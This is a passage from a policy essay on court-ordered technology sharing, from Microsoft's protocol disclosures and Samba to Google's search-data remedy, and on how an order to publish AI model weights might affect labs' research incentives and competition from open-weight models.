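Xerox's patents stayed the same after the company licensed them, but software changes with every new version and data goes out of date even faster. The longest test of an order to share software involved Microsoft. From 2002 in the United States and from 2004 in Europe, it had to explain the protocols, or communication rules, that Windows computers use with servers, the shared machines that store an office's files, run its printers and check its passwords. Microsoft took years to write documents that other companies could use. The clearest beneficiary was Samba, a free software project.

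### What the American judgment covered

*Final Judgment* (2002), issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, covered every protocol that a Windows personal computer used, without added software, to communicate with a Microsoft server. Software companies, hardware makers and internet providers could license these protocols on reasonable terms, but only to make products that worked with Windows. Microsoft could charge royalties and stop licensees from passing on their rights.

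The case was about Microsoft's campaign against rival browsers and other middleware, and servers had played almost no part in it. But the court reasoned in its *Executive Summary* (2002) that a server could do a similar job to middleware, because if people ran their programs on a server, it would matter less whether their own computers used Windows. The court refused the states' request for much broader disclosure, partly to prevent cloning and partly because many interfaces inside Windows were too unstable for other companies' programs to rely on.

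Because of this limited aim, the judgment did not cover the protocols that servers use with one another, as Page and Childers (2008) point out in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the European Microsoft Decision*. A rival could build a server that communicated well with Windows computers but could not fully replace a Microsoft server in a larger network.

The judgment also had a security exemption, which let Microsoft withhold any part of a protocol if disclosing it would compromise particular customers' antivirus, encryption, password or anti-piracy systems. It could also withhold anything that a government agency lawfully told it not to disclose. For other protocols related to security, Microsoft could require licensees to have no history of software piracy, show a reasonable business need, prove that they were genuine and viable businesses, and pay for an outside check of their finished programs.

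Three software experts, known as the Technical Committee, monitored compliance. The government side chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, gave it an office at its headquarters and let it study the Windows source code. The members could interview staff and investigate complaints, but they could not speak publicly about their work or testify about it in court.

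### Why the documents took eight years

Everyone involved expected the documents to be ready by February 2003. By January 2004 only 11 companies had taken licences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2004) gives several reasons. Some companies thought the royalties were too high, or wanted source code and not just a description of the protocols. Others didn't need the protocols, or hadn't paid lawyers and engineers to study a licence of about 50 pages. Some said they also needed technology the judgment did not cover. Microsoft promised a much shorter licence and free use of about two dozen protocols.

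The documents themselves were a bigger problem. The Technical Committee tested them by trying to build working software from them, and reported errors and gaps to Microsoft. In early 2006 Microsoft agreed to a 60-day deadline for fixing problems that were holding up the committee's work, and the committee identified 71 of these. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006), only five of the first 58 proposed fixes completely solved the problem.

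Microsoft then gave up correcting the documents line by line and began rewriting large parts of them under a senior executive, Robert Muglia. The new versions built on documents that Microsoft had started rewriting for the European Commission. The committee found those documents much better than the American ones. Licensees paid no royalties until the documents they needed were substantially complete.

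The rewriting took longer than the original five-year judgment allowed. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006), the government and Microsoft asked the court to extend protocol licensing from November 2007 to November 2009. In January 2008 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other provisions to the same date, at the request of some of the states and over the objections of Microsoft and the federal government.

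Judge Kollar-Kotelly wrote in her *Executive Summary* (2008) that "practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied" with the protocol requirement, and that the company could have produced good documents from the start if it had devoted enough resources. But she also praised Microsoft for cooperating and said the extension was not a punishment. She called the Technical Committee one of the most successful parts of the judgment because it had gone well beyond monitoring to test and criticise the documents. The states that refused to settle had originally opposed the committee, but they later hired their own expert to work with it.

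In 2009 the judge extended oversight again, until May 2011, as CodeGuru's *DoJ May OK Microsoft to Collect Protocol Royalties* reports. In December 2010, the last month in which the committee could formally report problems, it found far more in the documents than anyone had expected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011) reports 6,018 open problems at the end of that month, many times the previous peak. Microsoft and the committee resolved nearly all of them in less than four months, partly because the committee took over revising one group of documents.

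By then more than 400 Microsoft employees and temporary staff were working on the documents at least some of the time, including about 220 engineers and managers from the product teams. Much of their work also served the European order. The American judgment expired on 12 May 2011, after eight and a half years.

### What the licensees built

Six of the first 11 licensees planned to stream audio or video to Windows computers, and only one planned a general-purpose server that would use a wide range of the protocols. At least three already had licences from Microsoft for the same or similar technology. The disclosure was meant to produce a broad competitor to Windows, but the government doubted that this group would produce one.

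The programme stayed small, though more of its licensees came to sell products. In late 2009 it had 55 licensees, 14 of which were selling products, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. By April 2011 it had 49, and Microsoft understood that 24 were selling products. These figures leave out companies that used the documents without a patent licence. Microsoft had put the documents on its website in February 2008, and by April 2011 people had downloaded them more than 574,000 times, though a download doesn't mean that anyone built anything.

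Page and Childers concluded in 2008 that the American programme had been extraordinarily difficult, with "little apparent benefit" to rivals or competition. They wrote before the documents were finished, but no licensee is known to have built the kind of rival platform the court had in mind. Page (2009), in *Section 2 Symposium*, notes that the Justice Department's own report on monopoly cases cited the protocol requirement as an example of a challenging and controversial remedy.

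The wider case may have done more for innovation than the protocols did. *Innovation and Profitability Following Antitrust Intervention Against a Dominant Platform* (Thatchenkery and Katila, 2023) found that companies making business software to work alongside Microsoft's products innovated more after the government intervened, but became less profitable. One possible explanation is that Microsoft's dominance had discouraged new products but also limited how many companies competed for the same customers.

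The study can't isolate the effect of the disclosures, because the case also changed other things, such as Microsoft's contracts with computer makers, and usable protocol documents came years after the judgment. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an order only by how much innovation follows, since companies that innovate more but earn less may not be able to sustain that innovation.

### The European order and Samba

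The European order dealt directly with competition between servers. In 1998 Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for the information Sun's servers needed to work fully with Active Directory, the Microsoft software that keeps track of a network's users, computers and permissions. Microsoft refused. In March 2004 the European Commission ruled that the refusal was an abuse of Microsoft's dominant position. It ordered the company to disclose "complete and accurate" specifications for the protocols its servers used to handle files, printing and user accounts. The Commission also fined Microsoft €497 million, according to Out-Law.

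The Commission expected rivals to write their own software from the specifications, without seeing Microsoft's source code. Microsoft argued on appeal that this would not work for Active Directory. A large network has many directory servers that constantly update one another, and each computes its own map of the network. One of Microsoft's engineers told the court that a rival's server would need the same internal algorithm to produce the same map, so Microsoft would have to reveal how its product worked.

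Andrew Tridgell, Samba's founder, replied that Microsoft was protecting a "bubble of secrecy" and that the protocols between these servers were no different from the rest. In September 2007 the European Court of First Instance upheld the order. It thought a general description of the algorithm would be enough for rivals to write their own.

Samba's developers were better prepared than most of Microsoft's competitors to use the documents. Samba lets computers running Linux and similar operating systems do the work of a Windows server. Tridgell started it in 1991 as a doctoral student, by recording network messages and working out the rules behind them. By 2007 IBM, Apple, Sun and Novell all used Samba in their server products, but it still couldn't fully replace an Active Directory server.

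The price was an obstacle for Samba's developers, who had no sales from which to pay a royalty because anyone can copy Samba for free. In October 2007 Microsoft agreed to new terms. The European Commission's *Commission ensures compliance with 2004 Decision against Microsoft* (2007) says that the royalty for a worldwide licence including patents fell from 5.95 percent to 0.4 percent, and that a company could pay a one-time fee of €10,000 for the information alone.

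Microsoft also promised not to enforce its patents against non-commercial open-source projects, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Ends Fight With EU, Daily Fines Stop* (2007). Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Cuts Royalties in Europe* (2007) reports that competitors could seek damages in a British court if Microsoft broke the terms. But FFII objected in *EU tells open source to start paying MS patent tax* (2007) that even a 0.4 percent patent royalty would shut out companies that sold open-source software.

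Samba (2007) announced in December that a non-profit foundation had signed an agreement to obtain the documents for free software projects, and the foundation paid the €10,000. Developers had to keep the documents confidential for a time but could publish the code they wrote from them. The agreement did not include a patent licence, so Microsoft listed the relevant patents to help developers avoid infringing them. Page and Childers credit the Commission's technical trustee, Neil Barrett, with bringing the two sides together, and report that the talks sped up once Samba's engineers could speak directly to Microsoft's.

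Microsoft soon published the documents for everyone. *A year with the Microsoft Docs*, by Samba developer Bartlett (2009), described this as more than the European courts required. The Commission had already fined Microsoft €280.5 million in 2006 for supplying incomplete documents, and in 2008 it still added €899 million because the royalties had been unreasonable until October 2007. A court later cut the 2008 fine to €860 million, which left a total of more than €1.6 billion, including the original fine.

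The documents eventually led to a competing product. Samba released version 4.0 in December 2012, and The Register (2012) reported that organisations could for the first time replace Microsoft's Active Directory servers, which started at $501 each, with entirely free software. Samba said Microsoft's official documents had helped create version 4.0. In InternetNews' *Samba 4 Brings Active Directory to Open Source*, a Microsoft director also calls the documents and the company's testing labs "key" to the work.

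The remedy came too late for Sun, which had made the original complaint. Samba 4.0 came out almost nine years after the Commission's order and 14 years after Sun's request. Sun had settled with Microsoft long before then, and Oracle had bought Sun in 2010.

No good measurement exists of Samba 4.0's effect on the server market. Page and Childers argued in 2008 that if Samba ever matched Microsoft's products perfectly, it would "sweep the field" because it was free. Samba didn't sweep the field, and Active Directory remained standard in large companies. But server sales are a poor guide to Samba's importance, because many manufacturers build it into other devices that connect to office networks.

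The European order helped Samba more than the American judgment did, mainly because it covered the protocols that servers use with one another and eventually came with terms that a free project could accept. Samba also had the skills to use what it received, as the Japanese copier makers did after the Xerox order.

### Sharing Google's search data

The most important recent American order came in September 2025, when Judge Amit Mehta required Google to share some of its search data with competitors. In August 2024 a federal court had found that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. A search engine improves by recording what people look for and which results they click, so these contracts also deprived competitors of the data they needed to catch up.

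Google has to provide two kinds of data. One is a single snapshot of part of its search index, its catalogue of the web. The snapshot lists web pages along with basic facts such as when Google last visited each page and how likely it is to be spam, but leaves out most of Google's assessments of the pages' quality. The other is the record of searches and clicks that Google uses to build certain ranking systems. Google has to protect users' privacy before it hands this record over. Judge Mehta did not make Google share its advertising data.

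Only "qualified competitors" can get the data. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete in search. A technical committee helps set the standards and monitors compliance, as in the Microsoft case. Competitors can also buy search results from Google for a limited period, so they can serve users while they develop their own systems.

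An AI company such as OpenAI can apply on the same terms if it plans to compete in search. But Google does not have to share its own AI models. Judge Mehta saw chatbots mainly as new competition for Google, which was one reason he was cautious about stronger remedies, such as making Google sell its Chrome browser. He also barred Google from using exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini assistant. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal the next month.

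In Europe, the Digital Markets Act imposes similar duties without requiring the Commission to prove an antitrust violation first. Google must give other search engines, on fair terms, anonymised data about searches, rankings and clicks. It must also let other companies' products work with Android's features as well as its own products do.

In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google's duties on search data and Android mean in practice. For search data, the questions included which data Google must share, how it should anonymise the data and whether chatbot providers are eligible to receive it. The Android proceedings dealt with how rival AI services could get the same access to a phone's functions as Gemini has.

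Anonymising search data is difficult because unusual searches are both the most revealing and some of the most useful. A small search engine already sees plenty of searches for the weather, but it may have no record of how people look for a rare disease. A search that names both that disease and a small town could identify the patient. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, complained that Google's first European dataset left out about 99 percent of searches. A regulator has to decide how much usefulness to give up for privacy, and it can't leave that choice to Google, which benefits if the data is useless.

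### How publishing weights would differ

An order to publish an AI model's weights would avoid much of the trouble Microsoft had with documentation, because the weights are already a complete file. Microsoft's engineers had to describe behaviour that nobody had fully written down. A supervisor could run the published copy, compare its answers with those of the lab's own service, and probably find any serious discrepancy within days.

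The order would still have to define the model carefully. A lab may offer several versions under one name, or a service that sends some questions to a smaller model and spends more time on others. If the order named only the product, the lab could publish the weakest version. The supervisor would need to see what was running on the lab's servers, much as the Technical Committee needed the Windows source code.

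Model weights lose their value sooner than descriptions of Microsoft's protocols did. An office may keep the same network for years, and new Windows computers usually have to work with its older servers, so a description of a protocol stays useful for a long time. A published model also keeps working, but customers lose interest when better ones appear. Google's snapshot of its index also ages because it omits pages that appear later.

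An order that also covered the lab's later models would need rules about when a model is finished, which changes make it a new model, and how soon the lab must release it. Enforcing those rules would require much of the supervision that a one-time release avoids.

Microsoft's security exemption would also be hard to apply to AI models. The company could withhold passwords and encryption keys while explaining the rest of a protocol, because the keys were separate from the rules for using them. A model's knowledge of how to write a computer virus is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of ordinary programming, so a lab can't just leave out the dangerous part. Checking each licensee's history and business needs would be pointless if anyone could download the model. The clause that let a government agency forbid disclosure would be easier to adapt, since it could stop the release of an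 entire model.

Deadlines would matter more in an order to release an AI model than they did for Microsoft. When Microsoft's documents were late, the American court extended the remedy, which was reasonable because companies could still use the protocols in 2011. An extension would not restore the value of a model that a lab should have published two years earlier. Daily fines like those the European Commission used against Microsoft would work better, as long as they cost the lab more than it gained by waiting.

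## Do companies do less research once they are forced to share?

A lab facing a daily fine may publish a finished model, but it can still decide not to train another. A company pays for research before it knows whether it will succeed, so the profit from its successes has to cover the cost of its failures too. If the company were ordered to share every big success, its expected profit would fall and some research would no longer be worth funding. It might also continue the research but keep more of the results secret.

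The Wall Street Journal made this argument in an editorial soon after the 1956 decrees against Bell and IBM. It warned that "new ideas and new inventions may be lost" and that the government's victories might hurt the nation more than they hurt the companies (quoted in Scherer and Watal).

A company that is ordered to share its technology may do less research, and so may other companies that fear being next. Economists have measured the effect on companies under an order several times. They have little direct evidence on the others, because a company that never received an order has no obvious date on which its behaviour should have changed.

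### What Bell and Xerox did afterwards

Bell built on its own patents less after the 1956 decree. The estimates of Watzinger and colleagues imply that, from 1955 to 1960, Bell cited each of its patents 0.006 fewer times a year than it otherwise would have, a drop of roughly a third from about 0.019. Citations from other companies rose by more, 0.020 per patent a year. Total citations, including Bell's, rose by 0.016, though this estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

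Bell's research as a whole did not shrink. Bell Labs grew from 6,000 staff in 1950 to 10,000 in 1955 and 15,000 in 1965, and AT&T's reported research spending stayed at about 0.5 percent of revenue from 1949 to 1960. Bell patented slightly less in total than it would have if it had kept its late-1940s share of each technical field. It also moved its research towards telephones. The ban on entering other businesses probably explains this shift better than the free licences do, since Bell had little reason to invent products it could not sell.

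Xerox filed fewer patents after its 1975 settlement. Mamrak estimated how many it would have filed otherwise by using a weighted average of companies whose combined patenting had followed Xerox's from 1960 to 1972. Siemens made up two-thirds of the average, and Bell and Westinghouse the rest. Xerox filed about 16 fewer applications a year than this estimate, or about 30 fewer when Mamrak left out Bell, which faced another antitrust suit at the time. Other companies' applications rose by about 160 a year.

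Xerox's research may have fallen by less than its patenting. The company had to license most new copier patents issued until 1981, so it gained less from patenting an invention and had more reason to keep it secret. The drop in patenting would look larger if measured from the peak in 1973, when Xerox's applications jumped by about two-thirds just after the government's complaint, for reasons that remain unclear.

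Competition also gave Xerox a reason to do more research. In 1977 its chief executive, McColough, told colleagues that rivals had "out-marketed, out-engineered, outwitted" the company in major parts of its market. Scherer and Watal report that Xerox responded by working harder to improve its products. The company had compared new copiers mainly with its own older ones while its patents protected it.

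German chemical firms reacted similarly after the US government seized their American patents in the First World War. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) compares fields of chemistry in which American firms had licensed German patents with fields in which they had not. After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more German patents a year in each licensed field, an increase of 28 percent. The increase was 17 percent for patents that their owners thought worth renewing for at least five years. Patenting rose most in fields that had previously had little competition.

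But these firms had lost only their American patents and could still exclude competitors at home. The seizure was also a wartime measure, so inventors could learn little from it about whether they would keep their next invention.

### Other companies under decrees

The Journal's editorial prompted F. M. Scherer, then a student at Harvard Business School, to investigate with eight classmates. They interviewed 22 companies, many of them under licensing decrees, and received completed questionnaires from 69 companies that held 45,500 patents. They found that the decrees had little or no effect on research decisions. But the companies patented less and relied more on secrecy, especially for manufacturing processes, which competitors can't inspect as easily as products.

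In 1977 Scherer tested the question again with newly available figures on research spending. Companies under decrees spent more on research relative to sales than companies of similar size in the same fields, according to *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States* (Scherer, 2006). This is good evidence that research did not collapse, but it doesn't show that the decrees increased it. The government tended to sue companies with many important patents, and those companies may already have been spending heavily on research before the decrees.

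Surveys have asked companies what they would do without full patent protection. In Britain, Taylor and Silberston found that companies expected to cut research by 8 percent on average if they had to license their patents worldwide for reasonable fees. (Scherer, in a 2006 article, describes the question as being about losing patent protection entirely, a more drastic change.) Edwin Mansfield and colleagues found that 100 American companies would have introduced 14 percent fewer innovations without patents. The estimates for drug companies were much higher, at 64 percent in Britain and 60 percent in the United States.

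Most companies could manage without patents because copying was still slow and expensive. Economists at Yale surveyed 650 American research managers, who said that copying a major new product without a patent cost about 65 percent as much as the original research. They rated being first to market and having good sales and service as better protection than patents. Drugs are different because the main expense is proving that a molecule is safe and effective. Once the inventor has done that, another company can make the same molecule for a small fraction of the cost.

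An order to publish model weights would make an AI lab's position more like a drug company's than Xerox's. Xerox's competitors still had to design and build their own copiers, but a lab's competitors would receive the finished model. The lab would lose its secrecy and much of its head start, protections that companies under patent decrees could still rely on.

### Why a lab might react differently

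Bell had unusually little to lose by continuing its research, because its regulated telephone rates paid for much of it whether or not the patents earned anything. AI labs have no comparable guarantee of research funding.

Most decrees also dealt mainly with inventions that already existed. Losing an old patent doesn't make the next invention less profitable, unless the company expects to lose that one too. Bell could still charge for patents issued after the decree, at rates much like its old ones. The Xerox order covered several years of future patents, so it is a better test of the effect of a continuing duty. But Xerox could still charge fees for those patents, and it could keep new know-how secret once its duty to share manufacturing documents ended.

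Patent counts are also a poor measure when a company has a new reason to keep its inventions secret, because it may patent less without doing less research. Research spending avoids this problem but doesn't show whether the money produced anything useful. AI labs already keep many of their training methods secret, and a lab ordered to publish its weights might stop writing papers about the rest.

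The studies of Bell and Xerox can't show what happened to companies that feared being next. Mamrak thinks the Xerox case probably deterred few of them, because it was one of more than 100 such orders and did little to change expectations. That is plausible, but if the earlier orders had already led companies to invest less for 30 years, a study of what changed in 1975 would miss it. The first order to publish an AI model would be a much bigger surprise, and every leading lab would have to consider whether it was next.

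### What economic theory predicts

In *Optimal Patents with Compulsory Licensing* (1982), the economist Pankaj Tandon argued that forced sharing need not reduce the reward for inventing if the owner can collect a fee for long enough. A low fee over many years can earn the owner as much as a high price over a few, and it does less harm. If the extra charge on a product is halved, the owner earns roughly half as much a year. But the charge turns away about half as many customers, and each of them loses about half as much on average, so the yearly harm falls to about a quarter. Over twice as many years, ignoring interest, the owner earns about the same total and does about half the harm. In Tandon's model, the best patent lasts forever but comes with a compulsory licence at a limited fee.

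Collecting fees over a long period doesn't suit AI models, because customers move on to better ones. Letting a lab collect fees for 20 years is worth little if hardly anyone will use the model after two. A court would have to allow a higher fee instead, but the lab would have trouble collecting any fee if anyone could download the model for free.

*Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012) models an industry in which companies repeatedly compete for the lead. Compulsory licensing lets more of them compete, which encourages research. But a new leader loses its position sooner, which makes the lead less valuable and discourages research. In the model, the best policy gives more protection to leaders that are far ahead than to those barely ahead, because the prospect of that protection encourages every company to keep doing research. An order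 that applied only to the most advanced lab would do the opposite, giving the least protection to the company furthest ahead.

Watzinger and colleagues argue that the Bell decree did not have this discouraging effect. It applied to one company, which was not competing in the new industries where innovation increased. A start-up that built on Bell's patents did not have to share its own. But a law that made every leading lab publish its models would also apply to a newcomer that caught up.

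### The case against weakening patents

The law professor Jonathan Barnett argues that the decades of compulsory licensing were less successful than they look. Innovation was strong after World War II but slowed noticeably from the mid-1960s. A small group of large companies did most of the research, with a lot of government money, and most of the companies under licensing orders kept their market positions. Barnett therefore doubts that the period is a model for an innovation system that has to fund itself.

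Barnett gives a reason for this pattern in the Cato Institute's *Why Big Tech Likes Weak IP*. A small company with a strong patent can raise money from investors and license its invention to a larger company that has factories and customers. Without a strong patent it has less to sell, so research moves into large companies that can research, make and sell products themselves.

Barnett's finding and the Bell evidence can both be right, even though young and small inventors produced most of the extra citations after the Bell decree. The decree removed patent protection from one giant company and let newcomers keep theirs, whereas Barnett describes a period when courts were unsympathetic to patents in general. An order against a single dominant lab would be closer to the Bell decree, and a rule for all labs would be closer to the conditions Barnett criticises.

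The timing of the slowdown is weak evidence against compulsory licensing. The orders began in 1941, about 25 years before the slowdown, and much else changed in between. Scherer and Watal point out that the United States moved technologically ahead of other rich countries during the years of heavy licensing. Barnett would answer that public money made up for the weaker incentives. The effects of licensing and public money are hard to separate, but if Barnett is right, AI labs that depend on private investors might cut back more than the postwar companies did.

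The economist Arnold Kling quotes a broader objection on his blog, that cancelling many patents will almost always produce a burst of innovation because the inventions already exist and more people can suddenly use them. But the prospect of patents helped bring about those inventions in the first place. A study that starts on the day of the order therefore counts the benefit of wider use but not the role patents played in getting the inventions made. The quoted passage gets some terms of the Bell decree wrong, but its argument doesn't depend on them. The objection is a fair criticism of using the Bell result to justify repeated orders. It has less force against a rare order that follows serious wrongdoing, because an honest inventor has little reason to expect one.

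In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) also opposes early antitrust action in AI, citing Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm, which all seemed secure until the iPhone and Android displaced them. The article is mainly about partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies, not publishing models. But if market leaders fall this quickly without regulators stepping in, a regulator gains less by forcing them to share. A short lead also leaves a lab less time to recover what it spent.

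### How long a lab needs to earn its money back

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model. The model then earns $150 million a month, after running costs, for nine months until a better one replaces it. The lab recovers its money in a little under seven months and ends with a profit of $350 million. All these figures are invented, but *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) finds that closed models have typically been several months ahead of open-weight ones.

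Now suppose the lab has to publish the weights, and competition from companies offering the same model cuts its earnings to $30 million a month.

| When the lab publishes | Earned before | Earned after | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After nine months | $1,350 million | $0 | $350 million profit |
| After six months | $900 million | $90 million | $10 million loss |
| After three months | $450 million | $180 million | $370 million loss |
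| At launch | $0 | $270 million | $730 million loss |

A lab that published after three months would need another 18 months to recover the remaining $550 million, but the model would be obsolete in six months.

The same figures can be used to estimate how fear of an order might affect other labs. Publishing after three months turns a profit of $350 million into a loss of $370 million, a difference of $720 million. A lab that saw a 10 percent chance of such an order would expect a profit of $278 million and would probably still train the model. It would expect to lose money only if the chance were above about 49 percent. An occasional order would therefore do much less damage than a general rule, although investors who dislike risk might pull out before the chance got that high.

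The result depends heavily on how much business the lab loses. If most of its customers stayed and it still earned $120 million a month after publication, publishing after three months would leave it with a $170 million profit. The example also leaves out any lessons from training one model that help the lab build the next.

A single order might even speed up research. A lab whose current model was available for free would need a better one to sell, much as Xerox needed better copiers. But the lab has this incentive only if it expects to keep the next model to itself long enough to profit from it.

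### Delaying, paying or withdrawing

A lab could also change its schedule to avoid an order, as Bell did with its patent applications. If the duty to publish began when a model went on sale, a lab could use its best model internally and sell a weaker one. If the duty applied above a certain amount of training compute, the lab could stop training just below that amount. Customers would then get worse models, or get them later, even if the lab spent as much on research as before.

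Qiu and colleagues modelled a similar choice. A developer that has already built a general-purpose AI model decides how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company then adapts it for a particular use, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for falling short. Qiu and colleagues had in mind rules like those in the EU's AI Act, which exempt open-source models from some duties, so the penalty represents the burden of not qualifying for the exemption.

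The developer stays closed and pays the penalty, *p*, if

*p* < *θ* [*α*₀ + *α*₁(*δ* − *ε* − *c*)].

Here *θ* is the openness the regulator demands, and *α*₀ is the AI model's original performance, which also determines how much it costs to open. *α*₁ is its performance after the second company has improved it, which is assumed to equal the revenue. The developer's share of that revenue is *δ*, its gain in reputation from being open is *ε*, and *c* is the cost of running the model, which openness passes on to others. The right-hand side is what the developer would give up by complying, and it grows with both the model's performance and the openness demanded.

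For instance, take *α*₀ = 1, *ε* = 0.15 and *c* = 0.01, and assume the companies split the revenue equally. If the regulator demands an openness of 0.2, the developer complies once the penalty reaches about a quarter of what the original model would earn. If the regulator demands 0.5, complying would lose money, so the developer pays any penalty up to about half of those earnings and withdraws the model if the penalty is higher. In the full version, the companies renegotiate their shares when the rules change, so the thresholds would move, but the developer would still comply, pay the penalty or withdraw the model.

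Qiu and colleagues found that a well-chosen rule could benefit both companies when the original AI model was weak, because the second company's improvements were worth more than the developer gave up. When the original model was strong, openness mostly moved money from the developer to the second company. Frontier labs are therefore the developers most likely to resist, and a fixed fine is the penalty they could most easily treat as a cost of doing business. A court could keep raising its fines until paying them made no sense, but in the researchers' economic model, the developer can then withdraw instead of complying.

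The model leaves out competing labs and the safety risks of publication. It also begins after the developer has paid to build its system, so it can show how a lab might respond to an order once it has a system, but not whether the lab would have built that system if it had expected the order.

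## Would free access to model weights let rivals compete?

Publishing a lab's weights would help its rivals only if weights are what they lack. Developers in China and the United States have already provided a partial test by voluntarily giving away models only months behind the best closed ones, whose weights the labs keep secret. Many companies have built products on the free models, yet closed labs still sell a great deal. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of more than $65 billion.

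### What a new competitor would need

Compute is the most obvious shortage. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that might rival the best American systems, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Three days later Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because, although it had the weights, it didn't have enough computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted to pay, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

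Training a frontier model takes far more chips than most organisations can get. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, noted that Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. But a lab that is short of chips can still compete. American export controls have kept the most advanced chips from Chinese labs since 2022, yet a US congressional commission found that China could innovate "close to the frontier", according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

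Closed labs also have better data about how people use their models. They can see what customers ask for and where the model fails, and use this to train the next version. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't, because the model runs on other people's computers. Tan, Vincent and colleagues add in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that usage records end up scattered among the companies that host the model. Nathan Lambert suggests in his newsletter Interconnects (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026) that training directly on user feedback could let closed labs dominate in at least one area.

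There is less evidence about staff. Start-ups such as Moonshot have trained models close to the frontier, so people outside the leading American labs have the necessary skills.

Customers may be the hardest thing for a rival to get. Tan and colleagues noted in 2025 that no open model came close to the consumer following of OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Google and Microsoft could build their own models into Search and Office. A rival offering an equally good model for free would still have to persuade people to switch from the assistant they already have.

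Barnett is less concerned about these barriers. Large technology companies supply independent developers with money and computing power, and most developers deal with more than one of them, which makes it harder for any single company to shut a developer out. If Barnett is right, there is less need for an order of any kind. But developers' need for such partners also shows that they could do little with weights alone.

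### How far behind the free models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's newest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind. For each day, Epoch measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag was six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

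Epoch warns that its method may understate the lag. Closed labs don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. A company choosing a model for its own work is in effect running a private test, so the lag it notices may be closer to eight to ten months.

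The lag also depends on the task. The US government's centre for testing AI models judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June, to be about as capable overall as a closed OpenAI model from the previous December (CAISI, 2026). In cyber tasks, it matched a closed model only four months older.

### Who already uses them

American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading closed ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China reached this conclusion in a joint report in November. They also warned that American developers offer no open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on both price and performance.

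Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything. But even a free model can be slow to replace: DoorDash thought it might need six months to replace one that it had built into a larger system.

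The maker of Cursor, a tool for programmers, trained its Composer 2 model on top of an earlier Kimi model. Slashdot reported in July that SpaceX was buying the company for $60 billion. Cursor had many other assets, but it used someone else's weights to build a valuable product without first training a large model from scratch.

No reliable figure seems to exist for open models' share of all AI use, partly because a company can download a model and run it without telling anyone. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models, provides a partial measure. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, its users ran 119.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) through Chinese models. Chinese models had led the marketplace for 29 weeks, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily. But OpenRouter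 attracts people who shop around, and its figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Much of the demand for open models comes from their lower price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index of benchmarks, at 60 percent of the price. In another comparison, an open model was two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30 percent of the price. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that a cheaper model is good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

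Closed labs sell cheap models too, and an open model isn't always the better value. The US government's testers compared DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek was the better value on five, but its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

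The low prices may not last. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and are supported by state investment funds and subsidised compute. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

### What it costs to run a free model

The cost of using an open-weight model is mostly the cost of the machines. GLM-5.2's licence, for example, lets anyone run it commercially for free. The published file contains about 753 billion weights at two bytes each, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, or about 1.5 terabytes in total.

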